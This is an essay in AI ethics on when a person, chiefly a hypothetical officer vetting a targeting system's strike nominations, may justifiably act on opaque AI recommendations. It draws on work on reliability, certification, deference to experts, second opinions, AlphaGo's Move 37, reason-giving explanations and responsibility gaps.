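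"Computer-based scientific practice" concerns how well a system takes in the knowledge of its field. As a warning, Durán cites a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on the scale used for the heart models, but Durán calls it unreliable because it used only facial measurements and nothing that psychologists, lawyers or social scientists know about crime. A simpler reason to call it unreliable is that its good record was in sorting photographs of people who were wanted or convicted from photographs of people who were not, which is a different task from recognising a criminal.

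The officer's software could have the same fault. If the people who labeled its training data marked every building the army had struck as a "weapons store", rather than the buildings where soldiers later found weapons, the software learned which buildings the army tends to strike. It could then accurately reproduce old mistakes. People who know how armed groups hide weapons should have helped choose the labels, and the officer's case is stronger if they did.

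Durán's last type is the "social construction of reliability", by which he means debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by scientists and others. For example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would endanger patients with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted the objection, and work on the drug continued.

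A targeting system gets much less of this scrutiny. Its data and test results are usually secret, and the people best placed to dispute a nomination live near the building. An army could ask analysts from another command or an allied country to repeat the tests, but the officer would still be relying on fewer and less independent critics than the arthritis drug had.

Durán admits that indicators can conflict and that he has no general rule for weighing them. Two reviewers could read the same file on the targeting software, one impressed by the 930 confirmations and the other worried about the labels, and his theory gives no way to decide which is right. The theory is more useful as a list of questions to ask before buying a system than as a test of whether the system has passed.

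### Whether the officer can get at the evidence

On Goldman's theory, the officer could be justified in believing the nomination without knowing about these indicators, as long as the system is in fact reliable. But if an investigator asks why she believed it, she has to be able to show evidence, and Durán concedes that people have limited access to some of the indicators.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree with Durán that people can sometimes rely responsibly on a system they can't explain. But they want a theory that guides action, so users need reasons to think a system is reliable, and most users can't gather those reasons alone. In their example, a police officer might send a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA into a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have written parts of the robot's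 software, and nobody can vouch for all of them.

Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent bodies certify AI systems by testing them against recognised standards. Users could then reasonably take the certifiers' word. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model", which lists a system's main components and design choices, the problems its developers foresaw, and what they did about them. The certifier, rather than the user, would therefore still need some knowledge of how the system works inside.

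This largely answers the objection. The officer can't read a test report in eight minutes, but she can know that a competent body has approved the software for this province and these sensors. Schmidt and Blatt think trust in certifiers is reasonable mostly in liberal democracies, where free speech allows outsiders to expose misconduct. That condition is harder for an army to meet, because a military certifier works largely in secret even in a democracy. Inspectors with security clearance who report to a parliament could supply some of the missing scrutiny.

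They also object that reliability can't belong to the computer alone, because the belief forms in a person. When the robot labels an object "door, 100%", a novice takes this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits looks again. The robot's radiation map has a similar weakness, because its designers built it to detect radiation from solid objects and a contaminated laboratory may hold other sources. An officer who reads 0.87 as a probability will form a different belief from a colleague who knows it is only a ranking. The officers who use the software may therefore not match its record of 930 in 1,000.

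Durán has moved some way towards this view. The 2025 preprint of *Beyond transparency* defined a reliable "algorithm", while the published chapter uses the term "algorithmic system", which includes the algorithm's social and technical surroundings. His examples still come mostly from developers and scientists, and he says much less about training the people who read the system's output.

### A Geiger counter and a neural network

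Durán compares his indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope. Its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what the users report. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on neural networks, but denies that these are the same as the grounds for relying on an instrument.

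In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a tube of gas. An electric field drives that electron to knock loose others, which free still more, until there is enough charge to measure. At the right voltage, this has to happen. Users can depend on such a process without understanding it. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know why their lenses magnified, but light passed through the glass the same way every night, and they could learn by trial where the telescope worked and where it failed.

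Confidence in a computer simulation has another basis, since people chose its equations and numerical methods, know the principles behind them and could, with enough patience, do the sums by hand. Experts are trusted for yet another reason. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because the proof exists and somebody competent can check it.

Duede finds none of these in a neural network. Light from the warehouse reaches the drone's camera, but a learned formula turns the picture into 0.87, and nobody can state the principle by which it does this. Good test scores don't make up for what is missing, because several networks can do equally well on the test data and then behave differently in use, and even a large test may contain few of the unusual cases that turn up in practice.

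Durán's second and third types of indicator are a partial answer, since they require more than test scores. London's drug examples also seem to count against Duede, because nobody could state the principle behind lithium either. But lithium acts through a physical process that prescribing it does not change, so it has more in common with the early telescope than with a neural network. People who hide weapons, however, change their habits once they learn what drones look for. If they stop sending lorries after midnight, a record built on last year's lorries may be worthless, and the army would need fresh tests to find out.

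### How reliable is reliable enough

"Most of the time" is a vague standard, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that it should rise with the stakes. They borrow a well-known example in which a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and goes home without paying in a cheque. Most people would say he knows the bank will be open if the worst that can happen is a small fine, but that he ought to check if a missed payment would be a disaster.

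A little arithmetic shows what this means for the officer. Let p be the probability that the nomination is right, B the benefit of a correct strike and H the harm of a mistaken one. On these terms alone, she should pass it on only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B).

If a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, the probability that the recommendation is correct has to exceed 95%, so a record of 93% is not enough. If the software only decided which buildings a drone should photograph next, a mistake would waste a flight, and 93% would be more than enough.

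Schmidt and Blatt hold that the stakes help determine whether the belief itself is justified. Some philosophers reject this and would say that the stakes affect only what she should do with the belief. On either view, she needs better evidence for a strike than for a photograph.

Paul Humphreys raised the related objection in a 2020 talk that one error can be so bad that people should stop calling a system reliable, even though it hardly changes the statistics. If one of the 70 mistaken nominations were a clinic full of patients, the system's record would still be 930 correct out of 1,000.

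Durán replies that people should find out which indicator failed before they give up on the system. They can run it again under similar conditions, and if the error recurs, it is probably systematic. They can suspend their confidence when conditions change, as with face recognition once people started wearing surgical masks. Sometimes an indicator was missing. NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks doctors and scientists should debate and cross-check such critical outputs.

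The suggestion to run the system again is weaker than it looks because a trained network with fixed weights will usually give the same output for the same input, so nearly every mistake it makes will recur and count as systematic. The other replies are sensible advice for an inquiry, but they apply after the clinic has been bombed, and the officer needs to know beforehand how much harm a mistake might do.

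### From a justified belief to a decision

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a justified belief in an output is necessary for acting on it but not enough. Their example is an algorithm that detects whether a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because an infection could kill the child. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

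More accurate software could narrow this disagreement but not remove it, since the two groups also differ over which risk is worse. Patients differ in the same way. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long they prolong life may be entirely reliable and still put the wrong one first for a woman who would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma therefore want the software to show several suitable treatments with their risks, and the doctor to discuss them with the patient. They don't think the doctor has to explain the algorithm to do this. She can be responsible for using it, much as she is for using an MRI scanner she couldn't fully explain.

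The officer can't discuss anything with the people near the warehouse. Even if the record fully justifies her belief that weapons are inside, it covers only whether earlier nominations were correct. She and the commander still have to find out who else is in the building and whether the strike can wait until the street is empty, and decide whether destroying these weapons is worth the harm they expect.

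## The case for deferring to AI as laypeople defer to experts

If an experienced human analyst had nominated the warehouse, the officer might have asked for little more explanation than the software gave her. The analyst could probably have named a few things he noticed in the footage, but not explained how he weighed them. Some philosophers think it is inconsistent to accept such a limited explanation from a person but not from a machine.

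### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, collect evidence that people often don't know why they decided as they did. Judges try to ignore press coverage of a case, but research suggests it sways them about as much as jurors. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because the applicant is well dressed. People also accept very poor reasons from each other. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing.

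Judges explain their decisions by describing what they believed and how much each factor counted, and they aren't expected to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues would require no more of software. For example, a car insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, though they would probably accept a stricter one for machines that became far more accurate and fair than people.

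Three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from AI. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. If they are right, the double standard began as a mistake, but there could still be good reasons for it.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh offered two such reasons in 2022. One comes from the Lion Air crash, in which 189 people died after software on a Boeing 737 Max acted on a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it leaves out the design choice that engineers needed to change. Günther and Kasirzadeh think engineers have a greater responsibility to inspect and redesign software because doing so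 is far easier than rewiring a brain. Their second reason is that some networks have nothing like a judge's reasons that anyone could report. A network might detect dogs by multiplying the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's, and nobody can say what that means.

The Boeing example supports requiring manufacturers and investigators to understand a system's design, since they needed those details to prevent another crash. It doesn't show that the officer needs such details during her night shift. The aircraft's software also followed rules that engineers had written, so a similar investigation of a neural network might find much less.

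Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque as machines, but argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe, whereas AI systems differ widely in design, data and goals and change quickly. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes one of their stranger mistakes. Researchers designed a small printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A tired analyst may mistake a bakery for a weapons store, but his colleagues know that people get tired and can check his work. They would have no reason to look for a coloured sticker. The unfamiliarity of AI mistakes is a better reason for treating machines differently, though it would weaken as people learned how a particular system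 fails.

### The layperson and the specialist

Ross thinks both sides use the wrong comparison. Ordinary people making ordinary decisions owe others reasons that most people can follow, but specialists often can't give such reasons to anyone outside their field. A family that leaves home because forecasters warn of a hurricane acts responsibly without understanding the forecast.

She starts from a 1985 paper by the philosopher John Hardwig about a layperson who believes something on an expert's word. The layperson has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence, and is not competent to do it. He also can't assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig argues that the layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and that this makes the layperson's belief rational.

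All four conditions describe what the layperson lacks, and someone consulting an astrologer meets them equally well. Deference is rational only if the layperson also has reason to think the other person is an expert. Hardwig's rough test of an expert is sustained, prolonged and systematic inquiry. Ross thinks AI models can pass this test because they work by finding patterns in data. That standard is too weak, since the network that sorted criminals from other people by their faces would also meet it.

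Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions into three for using opaque AI where decisions substantially affect people's welfare:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale on which the opaque model will do it.
2. Transparent models can't in practice do the task.
3. Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time that the task allows.

The second condition is close to Rudin's mandate, so the comparison with experts matters only once interpretable models have fallen short. Ross's conditions also concern what anyone can do, whereas Hardwig's concern what one layperson can do. Under Hardwig's conditions, a patient may defer to a surgeon whose work a dozen other surgeons could check. Ross's conditions restrict opaque AI to tasks that nobody has managed by other means, which are also the tasks where its answers are hardest to check.

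She closes with three questions for anyone considering an opaque system. Is the context ethically significant? Could a transparent process, human or artificial, do the task equally well, judged on fairness as well as speed and accuracy? Do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task? Even when the answers support using the AI, she wants people to make the value judgements and watch for bias.

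Ross's last question needs rewording. The worse it would be to leave a task undone, the more reason there is to use the AI, but her wording makes the test harder to pass in such cases. She also leaves out how likely success and failure are.

### A loan and a warehouse

A bank that wants an opaque model to decide on loans would probably fail all three conditions. Staff and simple scorecards have handled large numbers of loan applications for decades. Interpretable models often do about as well on tabular data, and no lives are at risk while the bank works out an explanation. Ross expects her conditions to rule out many current uses of opaque AI. The bank could make a new case by showing that a new opaque model finds more applicants who will repay. But because Ross counts fairness as part of doing the task well, the bank would also have to rule out hidden discrimination by race.

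Whether the officer's software meets the first condition depends on how its task is described. It does if the task is to search every building in a province every night, which no staff could do. It doesn't if the task is to determine whether this warehouse holds weapons, because analysts have long identified weapons stores one building at a time. The software probably meets the second condition, since a points table can't read drone footage by itself.

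The third condition is harder to judge. Nobody could explain the model in eight minutes, but Ross requires an inability to explain it, and unwillingness to pay for the work doesn't count. The army had months or years before that night to study the software. Together, her conditions give good support for using software to tell analysts where to look, but much less for an officer deciding on the basis of the nomination alone.

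### Licences, second models and someone to ask

Patients seldom judge a surgeon's expertise themselves. They rely on medical boards and licensing bodies, which can also revoke a licence. Ross wants similar institutions for AI and mentions the standards organisations IEEE and ISO as a start. The independent certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt propose would serve the same purpose. But a medical board includes other surgeons, who can read a colleague's notes to find where she went wrong. Certifiers of an opaque model can examine its data, design and results, but can't follow its reasoning in a disputed case.

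Licensing bodies also earned their standing through a long history of success, as Ross acknowledges, and AI has no such history. She suggests counting epochs (complete passes through the training data) instead of years. This won't help, because a thousand passes through the same records don't test the model on anything new.

Her other, more useful suggestion is that developers could build several opaque models with different designs and different data and see whether they agree, since laypeople have some reason to believe a conclusion that many independent experts reach. Suppose two models each misjudge 7% of buildings. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only 0.49% of buildings, and when they agree they are right about 99.4% of the time. But suppose five of those seven percentage points come from labels that both developers took from the army's old list of strikes. The models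 then share those errors and are right only about 95% of the time when they agree, so an army gains little by buying a second model from a supplier that used the same data.

Koskinen argues that the comparison with human experts leaves out accountability. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, so they rely on colleagues who can answer for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the engineers who do. If nobody can follow how a network reaches its results, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. Koskinen also rejects the parallel with human minds, at least in science. Scientists want a justification that others can examine, even when a claim comes from an excellent colleague, and an opaque model may not supply one. She sees no problem when researchers use such a model only to generate hypotheses that they then test by other means.

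Full understanding is a demanding standard. The makers of lithium tablets can vouch for the drug's purity and trials without knowing how it works, and a software supplier can vouch for its labels and tests. A human specialist can also discuss the case at hand. A cardiologist may change his recommendation when a patient mentions an allergy. If the officer learns that a bakery rents the warehouse, she can call a human analyst, but she may have no way to enter this information into the software.

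### When the user is an expert too

The officer is not much of a layperson. She can read drone footage, and a doctor who receives a sepsis alert knows a good deal about sepsis. When such users disagree with the software, their position is more like that of an expert who disagrees with a colleague. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a well-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Neither has reason to assume the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident and add up the bill again.

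Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and a model that classify the same patch of skin differently and with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't check the model's reasoning, so she can't tell how much weight to give its classification. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring might seem reasonable because the model probably learned from the opinions of several experts. In effect, she would be accepting a vote among colleagues who have never seen this patient. But most of the paper concerns the drawbacks of relying on such models, including the risk of undermining doctors' authority.

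Clinicians disagree about how AI's expertise compares with their own. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, some compared it to a more expert colleague, others to a peer, and others to a less expert colleague. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 687 of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while only 70 agreed that the algorithm's should prevail.

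Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that the idea of a peer fits AI. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, and guidelines allow either. The software has compared the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has heard the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. Because they have different evidence, their disagreement doesn't show that either has miscalculated, and both may be partly right. The doctor would do better to find out what information the software lacked than to decide which of them has more authority.

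Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a simpler procedure, summarised in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). The doctor makes a diagnosis, and the software then gives its own. If the two diagnoses differ, the doctor can consult another physician. The order matters because a doctor who saw the software's answer first could fit her diagnosis to it.

Suppose a doctor misjudges 100 of 1,000 scans, the software misjudges 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 164 scans. If a second doctor settles those and is wrong as often as the first, about 16 errors will remain. Another eight will remain where the first doctor and the software agreed on the wrong answer, for a total of 24 errors instead of 100. The real total would be higher, since disputed scans tend to be difficult and scans that are hard for people are often hard for software too. Jongsma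 and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that doctors should bear the same burden of proof when they agree with the software as when they disagree with it. The eight errors that nobody reviews are a good argument for their view.

Second opinions also take staff time. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers letting the patient decide instead, but points out that patients can't reasonably choose between two authorities when they can assess neither. An army could put a second officer on duty for disputed nominations. It would be harder to have the first officer commit to a judgment before she sees the software's answer, since the software's nomination is the only reason she is looking at the warehouse. The army could hide the scores and mix in buildings that the software had passed over, but she would then have more buildings to examine in the same night.

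### Move 37

A second opinion helps less when an AI's recommendation is right but every competent expert would reject it. The standard example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, recalled thinking that people never play such a move because it is bad. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators regarded it as the move that won the game.

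Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, sees "unpredictable brilliance" in the move and expects military software to show it too. AlphaGo had played itself many thousands of times and kept whatever worked. It was also designed to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. Simpson imagines software that recommends that a commander send a tank into a town, where tanks are vulnerable and doctrine calls for infantry. If she refuses, she can defend her decision by citing accepted military wisdom, but she may give up a decisive advantage.

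Simpson argues that the commander can't judge the plan on its merits, because it conflicts with the principles she would use to judge it. She can only go by the software's general reliability, which is mainly the responsibility of the institutions that tested and approved it. So long as she follows their guidance, much of the blame for a bad result, or the praise for a good one, belongs to them. He also thinks that she has less freedom than a patient, who may accept a worse treatment in order to understand it because the risk is his own. She may not accept more deaths among her soldiers or civilians to get an explanation. If the software's plan is better and her military knows this, she has a duty to follow it.

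It is unclear how her military could know this. Simpson himself says that nobody can tell beforehand whether a surprising plan is better than the one a human would have chosen, or afterwards, because only one of them is carried out. A good overall record doesn't show that the software's surprising recommendations are reliable. Suppose 930 of 1,000 recommendations were right, but 950 of the 1,000 were ordinary ones that any competent staff might have made. The software could have been right about 920 of those and only ten of the 50 surprising ones. A commander who expected it to be right 93% of the time would greatly overestimate its accuracy in the cases where she most needed guidance. Armies would have to keep a separate record of surprising recommendations, and it would contain few cases.

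Go avoids most of this trouble. Its rules are fixed, everyone can see who won, and a later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself. Armies can run war games, but as Simpson points out, they don't fight the actual enemy in training, and the enemy adapts. Even in Go, AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee, where several of its moves looked bad and turned out to be mistakes.

Humans could also understand move 37. Fan Hui later explained that it made all the earlier stones work together. Simpson himself gives the reason for using a tank in his example: there are probably no enemy infantry in the streets, and a tank is fast enough to reach the far side of town before the enemy finishes digging in near a bridge. Any commander could understand that in seconds and send a drone to look for infantry. The problem for the commander in his example is that the software doesn't show her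 the reason.

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair think that the best strategic advice often won't have a reason of this kind. They think that more creative recommendations are harder for commanders to understand at first, and that any explanation the AI offers may be a comforting story. They compare this to Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. However, Sherman understood the plan and thought it was too risky. He also knew Grant and could trust him in a way that Koskinen thinks people can't trust software.

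For commanders who can't rely on explanations, Hill and Blair propose checks modelled on artillery. Gun crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim match, and they correct their aim by watching where the first shells land. Similarly, several independently built AIs would work on the same problem. If the AIs agreed, the commander would receive their recommendation; otherwise, people would step in.

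This is Ross's test of convergence again, and it has the same weakness if the systems share data. It also handles brilliant plans poorly, because a plan that only one system finds would count as a disagreement and go to human staff, who by hypothesis can't see its merits. Artillery calculations have a right answer that follows from physics, and a crew that misses can fire again, but a commander who has sent her army behind enemy lines can't bring it back to try another plan.

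None of this gives the officer much reason to accept a nomination that looks wrong to her. The software may have detected something she missed, but a source who has been inside the warehouse could tell her whether it contains weapons. That is a simple question of fact, unlike the merits of a strategy that only a superior mind could appreciate.

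## The case that experts must have reasons of their own

If a source tells the officer that he saw rockets in the warehouse, she can defend the nomination without mentioning the software. On a strict view of professional responsibility, she needs a defence like this before she passes on any nomination, however good the software's record is. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person who decides whether to act on a recommendation is answerable for that decision.
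2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons that bear on its merits.
3. "The system said so" is not such a reason.
4. So the expert must have independent reasons for acting on the recommendation, or must not act on it.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener counts people as answerable for what they do if others can sensibly ask them to justify it. As Müller remarked, a list of causes may not contain a justification. The officer may have passed the warehouse on because she was tired and the score was flashing red, but the commander wants to know what she thought counted in favour of a strike. Carroll (2026), writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, points out that soldiers must justify their decisions to political leaders and the public as well as to their commanders.

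But an answer can be very short. Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the parents can still demand an answer, because the driver caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. He may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. After a mistaken strike, the officer might similarly say that the army had approved the software for this province and that she followed the procedure. That would show she took care but give no reason for striking this building. People who accept the second premise can reply that, unlike the driver, who never chose to hit anyone, the officer chose to put the building forward for attack, so she should be able to say what favoured that choice.

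### Herbert's shortlist

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make a version of this argument about blame, though they add that the same explanations would help a person answer for a decision. They imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, whose software ranks applicants for a senior job. It ranks one applicant, April, low because she is a Black woman. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and rejects her.

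Baum and colleagues think nobody can fairly blame Herbert for discriminating. They rely on the widely discussed condition that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the description that matters. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault knows she is turning on a light but can't know she is electrocuting anyone. Likewise, Herbert knows he is rejecting April but can't know he is discriminating against her. If the software had shown him that it gave great weight to her college, hobbies and postcode, he might have noticed that the college was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then have checked how it ranked similar candidates.

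In a second version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, while the software has put her only in its top ten. She has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad, but none of this is conclusive. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert already agrees with it, and that he can't use it responsibly when he disagrees.

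Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Agreement can be useful, since Herbert has more reason to be confident if a system with different weaknesses reached the same result. A good track record can also settle a disagreement. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that Herbert and the software may have equally good track records, and that a track record can be hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant.

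### Reasons instead of causes

Baum and colleagues conclude that software advising a responsible person should give its reasons, as a human adviser would. They distinguish normative reasons, the facts that really favour an action, from motivating reasons, whatever someone took to favour it. A person who eats spinach for the iron has a motivating reason even though, as they point out, spinach is not a good source of iron. They want software to report its motivating reasons because these can expose its mistakes. They count a piece of information as the software's reason if it plays the right part in producing the recommendation, without supposing that software is aware of reasons.

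A useful report would list the considerations for and against the recommendation, how strongly each counted, and which ones cancelled or weakened others. Suppose Herbert and the software both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her place there and also as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that it cancels the value of the place but likes the idea of hiring someone from a rich, well-connected family. If he were told only that the software would have recommended April had her mother not paid the bribe, that would be true, but it wouldn't tell him whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the value of Yale. He therefore couldn't tell exactly where he and the software disagreed.

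In the warehouse case, a system that gives reasons might report that it treated lorries after midnight as a sign of weapons because it had no record of a business at the address. The officer could then look for a lease. If she finds that a bakery rents the building, she knows that this reason no longer holds. If she finds that the tenant is a front company for an armed group, she has a reason of her own, even though the software led her to it.

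It is less clear how to build such a system. Baum and colleagues suggest reading the reasons from a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations of this kind, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* the complaint that they merely rationalise a result. But even an inaccurate account of the software's reasons can point someone to a true fact. If Herbert reads in the account that April has less experience than the others, he can check her file, and any shortfall counts against her whether or not the software used it. As with the refused loan, however, the account may omit race, so Herbert can't use it to rule out bias.

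### Whether anyone is left to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for preventing such gaps. First, people who expect blame for bad decisions tend to take more care. The second reason is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has no one to be angry with, but people built and used the software that harmed April, so it seems April should be able to demand an apology from someone.

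Baum and colleagues doubt that responsibility always falls on whoever chose to rely on the software. A company may have bought the least biased system that anyone could build, and its developers may have had no way to foresee the particular combination of facts that led to April's rejection. With so many people involved, it can also be hard to establish who contributed what, and easy for companies to obscure it. They therefore want a person to make each decision, and to be able to see why the software made its recommendation. They allow exceptions where the stakes are low or where, as with self-driving cars, there may be no time to hand over control, but they allow none for autonomous weapons.

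The reply is stronger than they allow, and their own point about descriptions shows why. The officer may be unable to know that she is nominating a bakery, but if she knows the software's record, she knows that she is passing on a kind of nomination that is wrong seven times in a hundred. She is directly responsible for taking that risk with other people's lives. If not knowing the target excused her, an army could protect its officers from blame by giving them software that gave no reasons for its nominations. People can blame her, and the commanders who told her to accept the risk, if the risk was unreasonable. If it was reasonable and everyone took proper care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with the lorry driver. A gap in responsibility remains only where nobody knew or should have known about the risk, as with a bias that the accrediting organisation had no means of finding.

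Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have helped cause a crash they had a duty to guard against, and all of them can then owe the victims an answer. But the families of people killed at the warehouse could hear from a dozen people, each answering for a small part of the process, without learning why anyone thought the building held weapons. An army can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who will answer for the software, who for the nomination and who for the strike.

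### What the people affected can demand

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that explanations are needed partly because the people affected may demand reasons for what others do to them. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they have a moral right to some explanations, apart from any legal right. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her real-life example is from Washington, D.C., which used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. The fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

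Vredenburgh's argument rests on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to have some say in the rules they live under, adapt to those rules, and challenge mistakes. This interest is strong enough to support a right when people can't avoid an institution that has serious power over their lives. That right entitles them to know the rules, the main reasons for them, and what people generally have to do to get the result they want. It also entitles them to free help from experts, as welfare claimants once got from caseworkers.

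People usually don't need to know what led an official to a particular decision. Australia's "Robodebt" programme, which automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could contest their debts without knowing anything more about how the government had calculated them. But where an institution imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

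In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that most versions of such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to protect people. They think that only an explanation would expose some unjustified decisions, but that such cases are too rare to support a right. Robodebt is some evidence for both sides. Publicity helped people correct mistakes, but the government could have found the same fault by checking a few hundred notices against payslips before sending the rest.

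Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people with governing power owe explanations primarily to the political community that authorises them. They must use power for good ends, in the right way, and with the authority to use it. Citizens can't hold officials to account if they can't find out whether those officials use power in the right way and with the authority to do so. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. None of the constables can prove that they hold the post, so it is doubtful that their order to pick up litter gives a passer-by any reason to obey.

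Lazar wants explanations to cover which rules a system applied, what data its developers used, how easily small changes would alter its results, and who authorised each step. They don't have to include the model's technical workings. An army owes these explanations to the civilian population's elected representatives, in a secure setting if necessary, but not to its adversaries.

Lazar also wants decision-makers to reach the right decision for the right reasons. Someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. He thinks the same is true of a community whose officials follow opaque models. But the horoscope reader succeeds only by luck, while Ross's family leave home because of a reliable hurricane forecast, and they don't seem to lose control of their lives by doing so.

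Neither theory shows that the officer needs her own reasons for each nomination. An army could satisfy much of what Lazar asks by showing a parliamentary committee the software's rules, data, tests and approvals, and Vredenburgh's right mostly concerns rules and general methods. A better reason for the requirement is that the people near the warehouse can't present evidence before the strike. A welfare claimant can produce payslips and appeal, but the baker has no chance to produce his lease, so nobody will look for evidence in his favour unless the officer or someone on her side does.

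### Three recommendations without reasons

The argument depends most on the third premise, that "the system said so" is not a reason bearing on the merits. This premise is false in some cases. Suppose a chemical plant has an alarm that displays only the word "evacuate". It has gone off 40 times, and engineers found a dangerous leak 36 of those times. When it goes off again, the safety manager clears the building without knowing what the alarm has detected. If her employer asks why, "the alarm went off" is a good answer, because its alarms are strong evidence of a leak and an unnecessary evacuation wastes only an hour's work.

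Defenders of the premise could limit it to decisions that seriously harm someone. A long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of law offers some support for this narrower premise. In a prison yard, 24 of 25 prisoners kill a guard while the other hides, and nobody can tell afterwards which one hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but few people think a court should convict any of them on that figure alone, without evidence about that particular prisoner.

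Unlike the figure in the prison yard, the warehouse score depends on footage and signals from the building itself. It is more like the testimony of a witness who is right 93% of the time but refuses to answer questions. A court would hesitate to convict on his word alone, but his word would still give it some reason to convict. For serious harms, a more defensible premise is that "the system said so" is a reason but often not a sufficient one.

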